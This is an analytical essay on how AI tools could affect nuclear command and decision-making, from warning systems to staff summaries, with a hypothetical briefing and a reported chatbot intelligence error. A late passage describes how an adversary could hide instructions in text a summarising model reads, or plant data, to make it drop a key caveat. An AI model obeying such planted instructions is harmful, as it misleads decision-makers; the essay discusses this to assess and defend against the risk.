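# AI in nuclear decision-making as a security and cybersecurity vulnerability

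## How a decision to use nuclear weapons is made

To decide whether to use nuclear weapons, a state relies on sensors and intelligence services to report what an adversary is doing. Officers judge the reports, advisers brief a leader, and a communications network carries the leader's order to the crews. The nuclear decision chain is this whole sequence, from the first report until the crews carry out the order, including the people and procedures involved.

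A state could build artificial intelligence (AI) into its nuclear command systems, and much of the public debate concerns that possibility. AI could also affect the decision from outside those systems, if an analyst used it to summarise reports or a planner used it to compare options. An adversary might corrupt such a tool, or the tool might fail, and the people relying on its output might not notice. How serious this security risk is depends on where information enters the decision chain and who checks it. The American chain is the easiest to follow because the Pentagon and Congress publish handbooks and briefing papers about it.

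### Authority and machinery

US doctrine distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons through established command lines. The Department of Defense's *Glossary* (2020) defines nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as the "facilities, equipment, communications, procedures, and personnel" that allow presidential direction to take effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means.

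The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the US nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) system consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how the Pentagon built them piece by piece from the 1950s onwards. Together they must meet the "always/never" requirement, which means that the forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order and a weapon must never go off by accident or without such an order.

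Doctrine divides the work into five functions, which Shanahan sets out as follows:

- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces.
- Planning: writing and revising the plans for using nuclear weapons.
- Situation monitoring: collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and events of interest around the world.
- Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using nuclear weapons.
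- Force direction: putting into effect decisions to launch, to stop, or to destroy or disable weapons.

Shanahan lists these five as functions of NC2, while the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, lists them as functions of NC3. This difference affects what a promise about "NC3" would cover.

### One missile warning, step by step

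Suppose a missile is launched from Russian territory towards North America. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes of liftoff, according to Cortino and Murphy. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile as it coasts through the middle of its flight.

Both kinds of data go into a system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment. The Department of Defense divides the system's work into four stages. Surveillance is the detection and reporting just described. Correlation combines the sensor data with intelligence about potentially hostile events. In the warning stage, staff watch automated displays and speak to the sensor sites to check that the data are valid. In the assessment stage, the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organisation, judges how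 likely it is that an attack on North America is in progress. For areas outside North America, the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, makes the equivalent judgement. According to the handbook, the assessment combines sensor information with the commander's judgement of its validity.

The assessment goes to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in an emergency conference call, where military leaders describe the possible attack and explain the options. According to a separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, a military aide who is always near the president reportedly carries a satchel with a book of prepared war plans. The president can reportedly pick one of these or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command to draw up an alternative. The president can take advice but does not need anyone's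 agreement. General Mark Milley, when he chaired the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command.

To give the order, the president identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries, then transmits his choice to them and to Strategic Command. The command's operations centre in Nebraska can send emergency action messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines, and aircraft can relay the order if an attack has destroyed the fixed centres. Crews carry out the last step. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes a Strategic Command instruction that defines a measure of this step, the probability that crews will receive a valid message and perform every action needed to commit a weapon.

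A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that. If the president wants to launch before the incoming warheads damage American forces or the command system, every step above has to fit within the flight time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. The Congressional Research Service doesn't say how long the other steps take, so this figure is best read as an estimate of the time left after detection, assessment and the mechanics of launching, and no rule guarantees it. Former CIA director Michael Hayden described the arrangement as "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

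### Two kinds of sensor, and the option to launch early

The main technical protection against a false missile warning is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with two independent types of sensor that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a fault or stray reflection that triggers a false satellite warning is unlikely to produce a matching track on radar.

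Sources differ on how strictly the American system requires independent sensors to confirm a threat. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) says that the system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Department of Defense's handbook says that two sources "help clarify the operational situation" and give the assessment the highest possible credibility, which describes an aid to judgement more than a strict requirement. The practice works for missiles because they are hot and reflect radio waves, which different sensors can detect. It doesn't work for an intelligence report that an adversary's leaders have decided to strike, because there is no second physical signature to compare the report with.

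Launch on warning means launching nuclear forces after detecting an attack but before the incoming weapons land. (American documents often use a closely related term, "launch under attack".) This option creates the ten-minute decision, and analysts disagree about keeping it. Critics argue that the time pressure could start a nuclear war by mistake, and they cite false warnings during the Cold War. They say that removing the option would force a president to wait, which would bring better information. Defenders reply that a president is not obliged to use the option and can delay, because American submarines would survive a first strike. They also argue that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, the Biden administration's 2022 policy confirmed that presidents need not rely on launch under attack,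 though the Trump administration could restate or change that position.

The defenders also argue that a president and his advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous warning data as an all-out attack from Russia or anyone else. That is plausible when tensions are low, because intelligence and briefings have already led everyone in the conference to believe that such an attack would make no sense. If that belief were wrong, the same data could look quite different to them.

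### When a crisis lasts days

Most descriptions of nuclear decisions focus on a surprise missile attack, but the decision could also arise in other ways. The Congressional Research Service notes that even during the Cold War, planners considered a nuclear war that grew out of a conflict in Europe, or a more limited Soviet attack, either of which might have left the president more time. The United States has also never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so a president could face the decision when no missile is on its way. Shanahan contrasts launch on warning, where leaders may have only minutes, with cases in which they have days or weeks.

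In a slow crisis, satellites and radars may detect little, so the president relies on argument and analysis. According to the Department of Defense, the president's briefing covers how likely nuclear weapons are to achieve national or military objectives, and the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications of using them. The president also hears recommendations from senior advisers and may consult allies.

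A long process of staff work stands behind such a briefing. Military commands nominate targets. Engineers model how each target would respond to a nuclear explosion and record the result as a "vulnerability number" in a Defense Intelligence Agency database. Planners then match weapons to targets and calculate how likely the strike is to succeed. The handbook gives the arithmetic. The probability that a weapon arrives is

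PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

where WSR is the reliability of the weapon system, PLS the probability that it survives an enemy strike before launch, and PTP the probability that it gets through the enemy's defences. Multiplying PA by the probability of damage on arrival (PD) gives the damage expectancy:

DE = PA × PD

If all four inputs are given an illustrative value of 0.9, the damage expectancy is about 0.66. If an analyst has misjudged the enemy's air defences and the true PTP is 0.6, the correct figure is about 0.44. The error can't be detected from the final figure alone, so someone has to recheck the intelligence on air defences to find it.

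Slower planning and intelligence work also shapes the fast decision. Planners write the options in the president's satchel well before any alarm, and missile warning staff correlate sensor data with intelligence. A corrupted intelligence assessment could therefore affect even a decision made in ten minutes, although dual phenomenology (confirmation of an attack by two different types of sensor) gives some protection that slower decisions lack.

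### How other nuclear states differ

Russia's system is similar to the American one in scale and age, with hundreds of linked sites under a single decision-maker, according to Saltini and colleagues. They describe China's system as simpler and free of Cold War hardware, which makes it easier to add new technology quickly. India and Pakistan place the decision under collective bodies led by their prime ministers. Both countries keep their command hubs close to their political centres and have less infrastructure, which raises concern that one failure could disable the whole system.

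In France the president alone can order a launch, and the chief of the defence staff verifies and executes the order. The British prime minister has the same exclusive authority, but Chatham House's *NATO Allies' Nuclear Planning and NC3 Architecture* notes that the United Kingdom's missile submarines are normally at several days' notice to fire. Launch on warning hardly applies to such a force, and a British decision would depend far more on intelligence and advice than on a radar track. The American emphasis on deciding within minutes therefore does not apply to every state.

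### AI tools and what security protects

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text such as summaries, analyses and plans. An AI agent uses other software to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction.

A decision-support system gathers, ranks or summarises information, or recommends a course of action, and leaves the decision to a person. It does not have to contain AI in the modern sense. Saltini and colleagues list several kinds of automation in modern NC3, including algorithms that use sensor data to characterise a possible threat and command-centre software that presents options and their consequences. It is unclear what happens when machine learning or language models take over parts of that work, or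 of the intelligence work that comes before it.

Security specialists usually say they protect three properties of information. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read it. Integrity means that nobody has altered it and that it is what it appears to be. Availability means that it is there when someone needs it. Nuclear communications have long needed all three. CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* explains that encryption and rapid changes of radio frequency protect the confidentiality and integrity of messages. Backup aircraft and hardened satellites help keep communications available.

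The same three properties apply to AI. Shanahan uses the US National Academies' definition of AI "corruption", which covers an AI system producing missing or misleading results, becoming degraded or unusable, or exposing hidden information about its training. Misleading results are a failure of integrity and the hardest of these problems to handle in a decision chain. When a display goes dark, staff notice and turn to a backup. After a successful integrity attack, the system gives false output while appearing to work normally, so staff have no reason to use the backup.

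### What a promise about NC3 would cover

The Department of Defense's official definition of NC3 includes personnel, such as operators, security staff and maintenance workers, and the procedures that guide them in monitoring, planning and decision-making. A promise to keep AI out of NC3 hardware would therefore cover less than a promise to keep AI out of NC3 altogether.

Suppose an officer in a warning centre asks a language model to condense a stack of intelligence reports before the conference call. This does not break the promise to keep AI out of NC3 hardware, because no radar, satellite or launch console has changed. It does break the broader promise, which also covers NC3 procedures, because one of those procedures now relies on a language model. If a civilian analyst at an intelligence agency instead uses the model to write a summary that reaches the officer by the usual route, whether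 the broader promise covers her work depends on how one reads the doctrine. Cortino and Murphy include classified intelligence and open sources among the inputs to situation monitoring, which the handbook treats as a function of NC3. On that reading, her work arguably falls inside NC3. It falls outside if NC3 means only the dedicated systems and the people who run them.

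## The view that AI enters through people and procedures

Several analysts think AI is more likely to affect a nuclear decision through staff work, such as summarising intelligence reports, than by taking over the launch. They also think governments have given this route too little attention. Shanahan made the case at length in the journal *Arms Control Today* in September 2025.

He begins with the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. He supports the agreement but thinks it overshadows a harder problem: AI elsewhere in the military could give leaders false confidence in the information they have. When he wrote, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. But he called it "all but certain" that AI would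 enter them indirectly, through neighbouring systems.

### Shanahan's four concerns

One concern is that errors can cascade between linked systems. Suppose one model labels vehicles in satellite images, a second uses the labels to estimate how many missile launchers have moved, and a third uses the estimate to rank the day's threats. A labelling mistake changes the ranking, and the person who reads it never sees the images. Shanahan adds that several advanced models working together may behave in ways that nobody programmed. He also says that no simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise during a real crisis. This makes the concern difficult to test, because a smooth exercise is only weak evidence that the systems would work in a crisis.

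He also worries about AI in adjacent systems, such as surveillance sensors, conventional weapons and intelligence networks. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more non-nuclear systems feed into them or could. His example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to identify objects in images. The people making a nuclear decision may not know that such tools have shaped their understanding of events. They would then have no reason to ask how often the model behind a judgement is wrong, and in a crisis even leaders who know a model was involved may not have time to ask.

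Shanahan thinks large language models in ordinary staff work arguably pose a more immediate and underestimated risk, even though they seem remote from nuclear weapons. He considers them too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Developers also have very little real material on nuclear decisions to train them with, since states have used nuclear weapons only twice in war and have seriously considered using them in only a few crises. Shanahan expects AI to match or exceed people in more national security work over time, so the brittleness may fade. That would not resolve his other concern, that the models' output can pass into broader assessments, and from there into nuclear planning, without anyone recording its source. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

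Shanahan's last concern is AI agents, which he thinks militaries will very probably adopt for operations and intelligence analysis. An agent could gather reports, select the important ones and pass on a conclusion without a person choosing what to leave out. He expects it to be much harder to enforce limits on what agents may do than to direct them towards a task.

Shanahan sees clear value in military AI for warhead safety and scientific work, and he is also wary of people who dismiss a machine's contribution on gut instinct. His main demand is that governments study where AI influences nuclear decisions, including in systems that nobody classes as nuclear.

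### Why human control may not be enough

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams calls keeping a human in the loop, the usual reassurance, important but insufficient. Even if a person has to take or approve the final action, she writes, leaders may be relying on assessments that AI produced, and AI may speed up events so much that people have to rely on it to keep up. In either case, she finds it unclear what "meaningful human control" would consist of.

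The first of these reasons does not depend on speed. A president could take a week over a decision, consult everyone and approve every step in person, and still act on a false account of what the adversary is doing. The human-in-the-loop rule determines who decides but does not affect whether that person's information is true.

Williams also says that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand the models. She says AI is already used for intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, citing the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Those are conventional conflicts, so their relevance to nuclear operations is an inference, though a reasonable one where the same agencies and tools serve both conventional and nuclear operations.

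CSIS's *Left of Launch* comes to much the same view by asking where nuclear organisations would find AI useful. It lists four areas:

- security and defence
- intelligence and the indicators that warn of an attack
- modelling, simulation and data analysis
- logistics and maintenance

All four come well before any launch decision, hence the title. (Missile-defence specialists use the same phrase for attacks on an enemy's missiles before launch, as in CSIS's *AI at the Nexus of Nuclear Deterrence*.) Vision models might detect that an adversary's mobile launchers have moved, and other software might choose where to point satellites next, while a human still makes every decision about nuclear use. Senior decision-makers may not realise that AI is involved. The essay concludes that where excluding AI isn't feasible, the nuclear community will probably have to manage the risk.

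### Entanglement with conventional forces

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer write that AI could raise nuclear risk when used in NC3, in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, or in military systems with no nuclear role. They focus on the non-nuclear systems, which researchers have studied relatively little.

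These systems matter because nuclear and conventional forces are entangled, meaning that they share sensors, command systems or means of delivery. For example, American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system launches short-range missiles that can carry either kind of warhead.

Entanglement means AI can enter nuclear decisions without anyone proposing it. If an air force adds a model to a shared satellite network to spot conventional missiles sooner, the same model may also help characterise a nuclear attack. Entanglement also makes an adversary's actions easy to misread. In an example from Chernavskikh and Palayer, a state uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

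The paper also looks at decision-support systems, which may describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. Even a system that only describes can lead a reader towards escalation through its layout or wording. Predictive systems do well when physical laws govern the outcome, such as where a missile will land. They do much worse at inferring an adversary's intentions, which the president most needs to know in a slow crisis. The paper concludes that these systems leave people in the process but undermine the conditions they need to exercise judgement.

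Part of the paper concerns a different danger, that autonomous conventional weapons might become good enough at finding an adversary's nuclear forces to tempt either side to strike early. This could happen even if every briefing were accurate.

The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) agrees that systems adjacent to NC3 can influence escalation even when NC3 itself contains no AI. It adds that NC3 varies between states and outsiders lack information about it, so a finding about one country may not apply to another.

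### The argument in premises

Put together, the strongest version of the argument has six premises. "Certified" here describes systems that the military has formally approved for nuclear command.

1. Nuclear decisions depend on intelligence, briefings and plans that people prepare outside certified NC3 systems. (Factual claim.)
2. Those people use AI tools in this work, or soon will. (Factual claim.)
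3. The tools sometimes give false or misleading output while appearing to work normally, either through error or because an adversary has interfered. (Factual claim.)
4. People will sometimes fail to catch the fault before it reaches a leader, and the leader may not know that AI was involved. (Factual claim.)
5. Some of the resulting mistakes would make a leader more likely to use nuclear weapons, or to take a step that leads to their use. (Factual claim, though with so few real cases people have to rely heavily on judgement.)
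6. The harm would be so great that even a small added chance of it justifies precautions now. (Judgement.)

On this view, a state could keep AI out of every certified NC3 system and a human in charge of every launch, and still face a nuclear risk from AI that warrants precautions.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since American planners calculate the effects of a strike from intelligence that others have gathered. Critics fear the practice described in the second, but some people recommend it, including Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, warns against reducing human involvement in launch decisions but urges the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate.

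Few people would deny that the third premise holds for ordinary errors, but it is harder to say whether an adversary could reach the tools. Supporters and sceptics probably differ most on the fourth, because intelligence agencies have long employed people to check each other's work. For the sixth, Shanahan appeals to the precautionary principle, the idea that a grave enough danger justifies action before the evidence is complete. Someone could accept all the factual claims and still reply that precautions can do harm, for example if analysts without AI missed a real warning.

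Harm follows only if premises 2 to 5 all hold for the same piece of information. The chance of that must be tiny for a single summary, but staff might write thousands of summaries during a long crisis, and a tool with a consistent flaw could repeat it in many of them. The argument therefore shows that the risk exists but not how large it is, and neither Shanahan nor Chernavskikh and Palayer estimate its size.

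### A hypothetical briefing

In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states are in the second week of a crisis. An intelligence agency in one of them receives a long report that the adversary has moved missile launchers out of their bases and that crews may have loaded nuclear warheads. The report's author cautions that the claim about warheads comes from one person who did not see the loading, and that the adversary moved its launchers in the same way during an exercise last year.

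1. An analyst with forty reports to read asks a language model for a summary of this one. The summary keeps the claim about warheads and drops the caveat.
2. A staff officer copies the summary into the morning briefing.
3. Planning staff use a second AI tool to search recent documents. Its answer states that the adversary has loaded warheads and cites both the summary and the briefing.
4. An adviser takes the two citations for two sources and tells the president that intelligence has confirmed the loading.

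No certified NC3 system contains AI, only the president can order a launch, and nobody has broken a rule about nuclear weapons. The president may still raise the alert level of the nuclear forces, or consider striking first, because of something one person heard.

Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical chain, in which AI assistants summarise a missile strike invented for a military exercise, include it in a briefing and then retrieve it. The label marking the strike as fictional is lost along the way, and an officer receives three consistent accounts that all derive from one invented event.

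The table shows how the existing safeguards would apply to the warhead report, first if the model dropped the caveat by accident and then if an adversary caused the omission.

| Safeguard | Accidental omission | Omission caused by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Human authority over launch | Works as intended, but the president decides on a false account | Same |
| Dual phenomenology | Does not act, because no missile is in flight for satellites and radars to detect | Same |
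| Testing and isolation of certified NC3 systems | Does not act, because both AI tools are outside those systems | Same, and the adversary never needs to break into NC3 |
| Encryption and authentication of messages | Does not act, because every message is genuine | Stops forged messages, but not a false summary that a real analyst sends |
| Analyst's comparison of the summary with the report | Would catch the error, if she makes it | Would catch it if the report is intact, but not if the adversary has altered the report too |
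| Tracing of citations by staff or the adviser | Would show that both lead back to one report | Also works, unless the adversary has planted other reports that agree |
| New intelligence from a separate source | Could correct the error, given time | Less dependable, because the adversary can choose a subject on which other evidence is scarce |
| Questions from other advisers | Could help, if someone asks what "confirmed" rests on | Same, though the adversary may choose a moment when nobody has time |

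The technical safeguards protect the warning sensors, the certified systems and the messages between them, all of which work properly in this case. Catching the error depends on a person going back to the original report or finding separate evidence. SIPRI similarly proposes training users to challenge AI recommendations, cross-checking information from several sources, and requiring authorisation from several people before any nuclear use. Involving more people would help only if they did not all rely on the same briefing, since the missing caveat would otherwise mislead them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that seemed independent.

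Presenters at a 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop were less worried about AI output that people can validate without time pressure than about output meant for rapid decisions (FAS, 2025). By that standard, the summary in step 1 is a low-risk use, since the analyst has the original report and enough time to open it. The case goes wrong because she doesn't check it. The attendees also knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to bring more AI into NC3, and a summarising tool at an intelligence agency might not count as such a proposal.

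RAND's *Implications of the future information environment for the UK's nuclear strategy* (2026), which Britain's Ministry of Defence commissioned, recommends that defence organisations have effective tools to "detect, verify and triangulate information". Triangulating means comparing a claim with independent sources. In the hypothetical case, this would mean looking for evidence about the warheads that did not come from the original report.

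An adversary might make a model drop a caveat by hiding instructions in text the model reads, or by planting material in the data it relies on. Accidental omissions will mostly happen on quiet days and in reports that nobody acts on, whereas an adversary can wait for a crisis and choose the caveat that matters. It could also try to cause the same omission in several tools, so that comparing their outputs would not reveal it.

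A state that has not loaded its warheads usually has little reason to convince a nuclear-armed opponent that it has, unless it is bluffing, but a third country that wanted the two to fight might. A state preparing to attack would want the opposite error, a summary that left out the alarming sentence and kept the reassuring ones. Staff who look only for false alarms could miss this omission. Either error would look like an ordinary bad summary, so investigators might never learn that someone had caused it.

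### The Chinese ship

Something close to the first two steps reportedly happened in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a report, circulated across the US military, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (Israel National News) relays that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

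Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the error. All the sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

If the account is right, it supports the second and third premises, because an analyst used AI for intelligence work on a serious matter and the output was wrong. The second use of AI also matters because it gave a chatbot's mistake the same format as any other report. The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. The error got past enough people to launch aircraft, but people did catch it before anyone boarded the ship. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that no information is available on which checks the report went through before it reached the people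 preparing the operation. Officials also told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*.

The case doesn't bear directly on the fifth premise. Nobody was considering using nuclear weapons, and even a clash at sea between two nuclear powers would have been many steps away from nuclear use.

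### What was always true of bad intelligence

Long before language models existed, people dropped caveats, analysts mistook one source for two, advisers overstated what they knew, and states deceived each other. Shanahan concedes that some effects of AI "might not differ substantively from the pre-AI era", though he thinks compounding failures could be catastrophic. Chernavskikh and Palayer likewise say that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is an old problem in armed forces that have long used automated systems.

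False information has also entered nuclear warning systems without any AI. On 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond NORAD's headquarters, and American air-defence aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review. Other sensors could look for the missiles supposedly in flight, unlike the loaded warheads in the hypothetical report.

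Some of the risks do seem new. Forty analysts who each summarise their own reports will make different mistakes, but if they all use one model, they may all lose the same kind of caveat. A colleague can ask a human analyst why she left something out, but may not get a reliable explanation from an opaque model. Adversaries could also change what a summary contains without recruiting or deceiving the analyst who requested it. Speed is more a difference of degree than a new risk. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, some intelligence officials told CNN that AI is putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, which leaves less time to check each one.

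None of this shows that AI makes intelligence worse overall. An analyst who carefully reads thirty-nine of forty reports still misses any caveats in the last one. In February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who held humans responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times account that investigators later identified two central failures: staff had missed a note from an intelligence analyst, and the military's systems did not share information with each other. The Decoder adds that AI is supposed to close such gaps. A tool that showed planners the analyst's note might have prevented the strike.

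## The view that AI under human authority makes nuclear decisions safer

Several current and former officials argue that AI would make nuclear decisions safer, provided people keep the authority to decide. They expect it to give a president better information, more options and more time. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, made the military's case in a written statement for a hearing on 26 March 2025 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026).

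Cotton wrote that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". (Peters quotes the first phrase without the word "human".) Cotton also looked for ways to bring AI into the architecture of the nuclear systems themselves, beyond the neighbouring systems that worry Shanahan.

TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports a talk by Cotton. If a president asked how to carry out a particular idea, Cotton said, he might have to promise an answer in a couple of hours, but he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes. He thought AI could save time in preparing intelligence products and tracking the state of his own forces. He ruled out anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

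Other officers quoted by TWZ want AI in the communications network. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict when equipment will need maintenance, which would reduce unexpected interruptions. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants it to choose the fastest and most secure route for an order from the president to the crews. He said that a human operator could not tell which of the many routes an adversary had compromised. He also said that a person must stay in the loop to make sure the data is right, because AI is only as good as its data. These two remarks are hard to reconcile, since an operator who can't judge the routes would struggle to check the AI's choice.

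### The comparison with today's staff

Christopher Ford, a former senior arms control official at the State Department, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that people should judge an AI tool against the support a president has now. His impression is that if a president facing a missile warning wants to change a prepared plan by sparing some targets and adding others, staff have almost no time to work out the military effect or the harm to civilians. He thinks a well-designed tool could do that work and leave more room for moral judgement. He accepts that the president might choose better with many experienced advisers and days to think, but the president would have neither during a missile warning.

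Jordan Schneider, who hosted ChinaTalk's March 2026 discussion *Nukes and AI*, made a similar comparison for intelligence work. He expects that within five or ten years AI agents will collect and combine intelligence more thoroughly than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old". His guest Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, said that was probably right.

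It would be unreasonable to demand a flawless machine while accepting tired and hurried people. But Ford's argument is strongest when the president has the least time to decide. In a crisis that lasts for weeks, the president has experienced advisers and time to consult them, so an AI tool would have to improve on much better human decision-making.

Cotton, Peters, Vaddi and Ford all want people to keep working alongside the tools, so the right test would compare staff who have a tool with staff who don't, given the same reports and deadline. A tool might outperform a tired analyst and still make the team perform worse if she stopped reading the reports herself. None of the four cites such a test for nuclear work.

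### Reading the sensors

One proposed use is fusion, or combining data from several sensors and intelligence sources into one picture. Software has to match reports of the same object, align them in time and place, and estimate what the object is and where it is going. Vaddi thinks an advanced model inside NC3 could do this faster than people, and perhaps more accurately. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* describes a 2025 debate where the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro made the same case for using AI to classify missiles and predict their flight paths.

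Her opponent, Paul Scharre, who once led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons, raised the same concern as Shanahan about the lack of training data. He expected AI to fail in conditions unlike its training, possibly after a long peacetime record had led people to trust it. Models have improved considerably since then, but the training data is still lacking. His objection applies more to recognising a mass attack or judging why an adversary has launched than to recognising a single missile, because militaries regularly observe real launches. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Rana Agahi (2026) similarly argues that AI may detect a launch well but still lack the political and military context needed to tell whether it is a threat.

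Fusion could also undermine dual phenomenology. Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite and a radar each give a false warning on one night in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will give one on the same night once in a million nights. Now suppose that one program processes both sets of data, and a fault makes it report a missile in both on one night in 10,000. False warnings that seem to come from two independent sources would become about a hundred times more common. Engineers could prevent this by processing the two sets of data separately until a person had seen both results, though this would lose some of fusion's speed.

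Published test figures exist for a narrower use of machine learning. Warning satellites produce many false tracks, signals that resemble a missile but come from something else. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Lisa Sodders, 2023), an article from the Space Force's Space Systems Command, reports that staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month. About 1,200 false alarms occur for every real event, which implies five or six real events a month.

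The software examines dozens of features of each track, including its motion, speed and altitude, and classifies it as real or false while the data is still arriving. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 tracks, the software could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event. At that rate, operators would see about 240 false tracks for each real one instead of 1,200.

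This saves staff a lot of attention, but it doesn't mean 80% fewer false warnings to the president, because staff already dismiss almost all of these tracks. The result for real events is also hard to interpret because Sodders doesn't say how many of the tracks were real. If the sample had the same mix as normal traffic, it contained about 83 real events. Keeping all 83 would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. A sample with more real events would support a stronger conclusion.

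Accounts of the software also differ on what operators would see. According to Sodders, the aim is to show them fewer false events. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing the software, told C4ISRNET that it would still show a doubtful track to an operator, who would make the decision. If the software removed a real track instead of showing it with the wrong label, the operator would have no chance to correct the mistake. Stengel added that developers have to update the training as other countries introduce new weapons. Until they do, the software is most likely to misjudge unfamiliar missiles.

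Agahi describes two further ways to check a warning. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also look for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a malfunction, which would help because technical failures have caused several false alarms. But an unfamiliar kind of attack might also produce unusual readings, and a tool that classified them as a malfunction would hide the attack. Agahi presents both techniques as possibilities and cites no test results for either.

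### Exploring how an adversary might react

Peters proposes an escalation model that would combine profiles of individual Chinese leaders, China's assumed objectives, the forces on each side and how much each side believes is at stake. Planners would describe an action, and the model would estimate the probability of each possible response.

In his example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model gives these probabilities:

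| Possible Chinese response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| A nuclear strike on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| A nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

Commanders could also use the model to compare nuclear options after a Chinese first strike and look for the one most likely to end the war. Peters wants them to treat its output as one input among several, and he says AI should never have the authority to choose targets or courses of action. He argues that refusing to use AI would be irresponsible if it can predict an adversary's response better than people can.

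It would be very difficult to find out whether AI can forecast a nuclear response accurately. The example puts the total chance of one at 12%. If that were correct, ten similar and independent crises would all pass without nuclear use about 28% of the time, compared with about 74% if the true chance were 3%. Even ten crises without nuclear use would therefore be only modest evidence against the model's figure, and history doesn't offer ten similar crises. Human experts can't prove the accuracy of their forecasts either, which helps Peters's case. But an adviser who calls a nuclear response "unlikely" makes clear that the judgement is rough, while a figure of 2% looks more precise than anyone has shown it to be.

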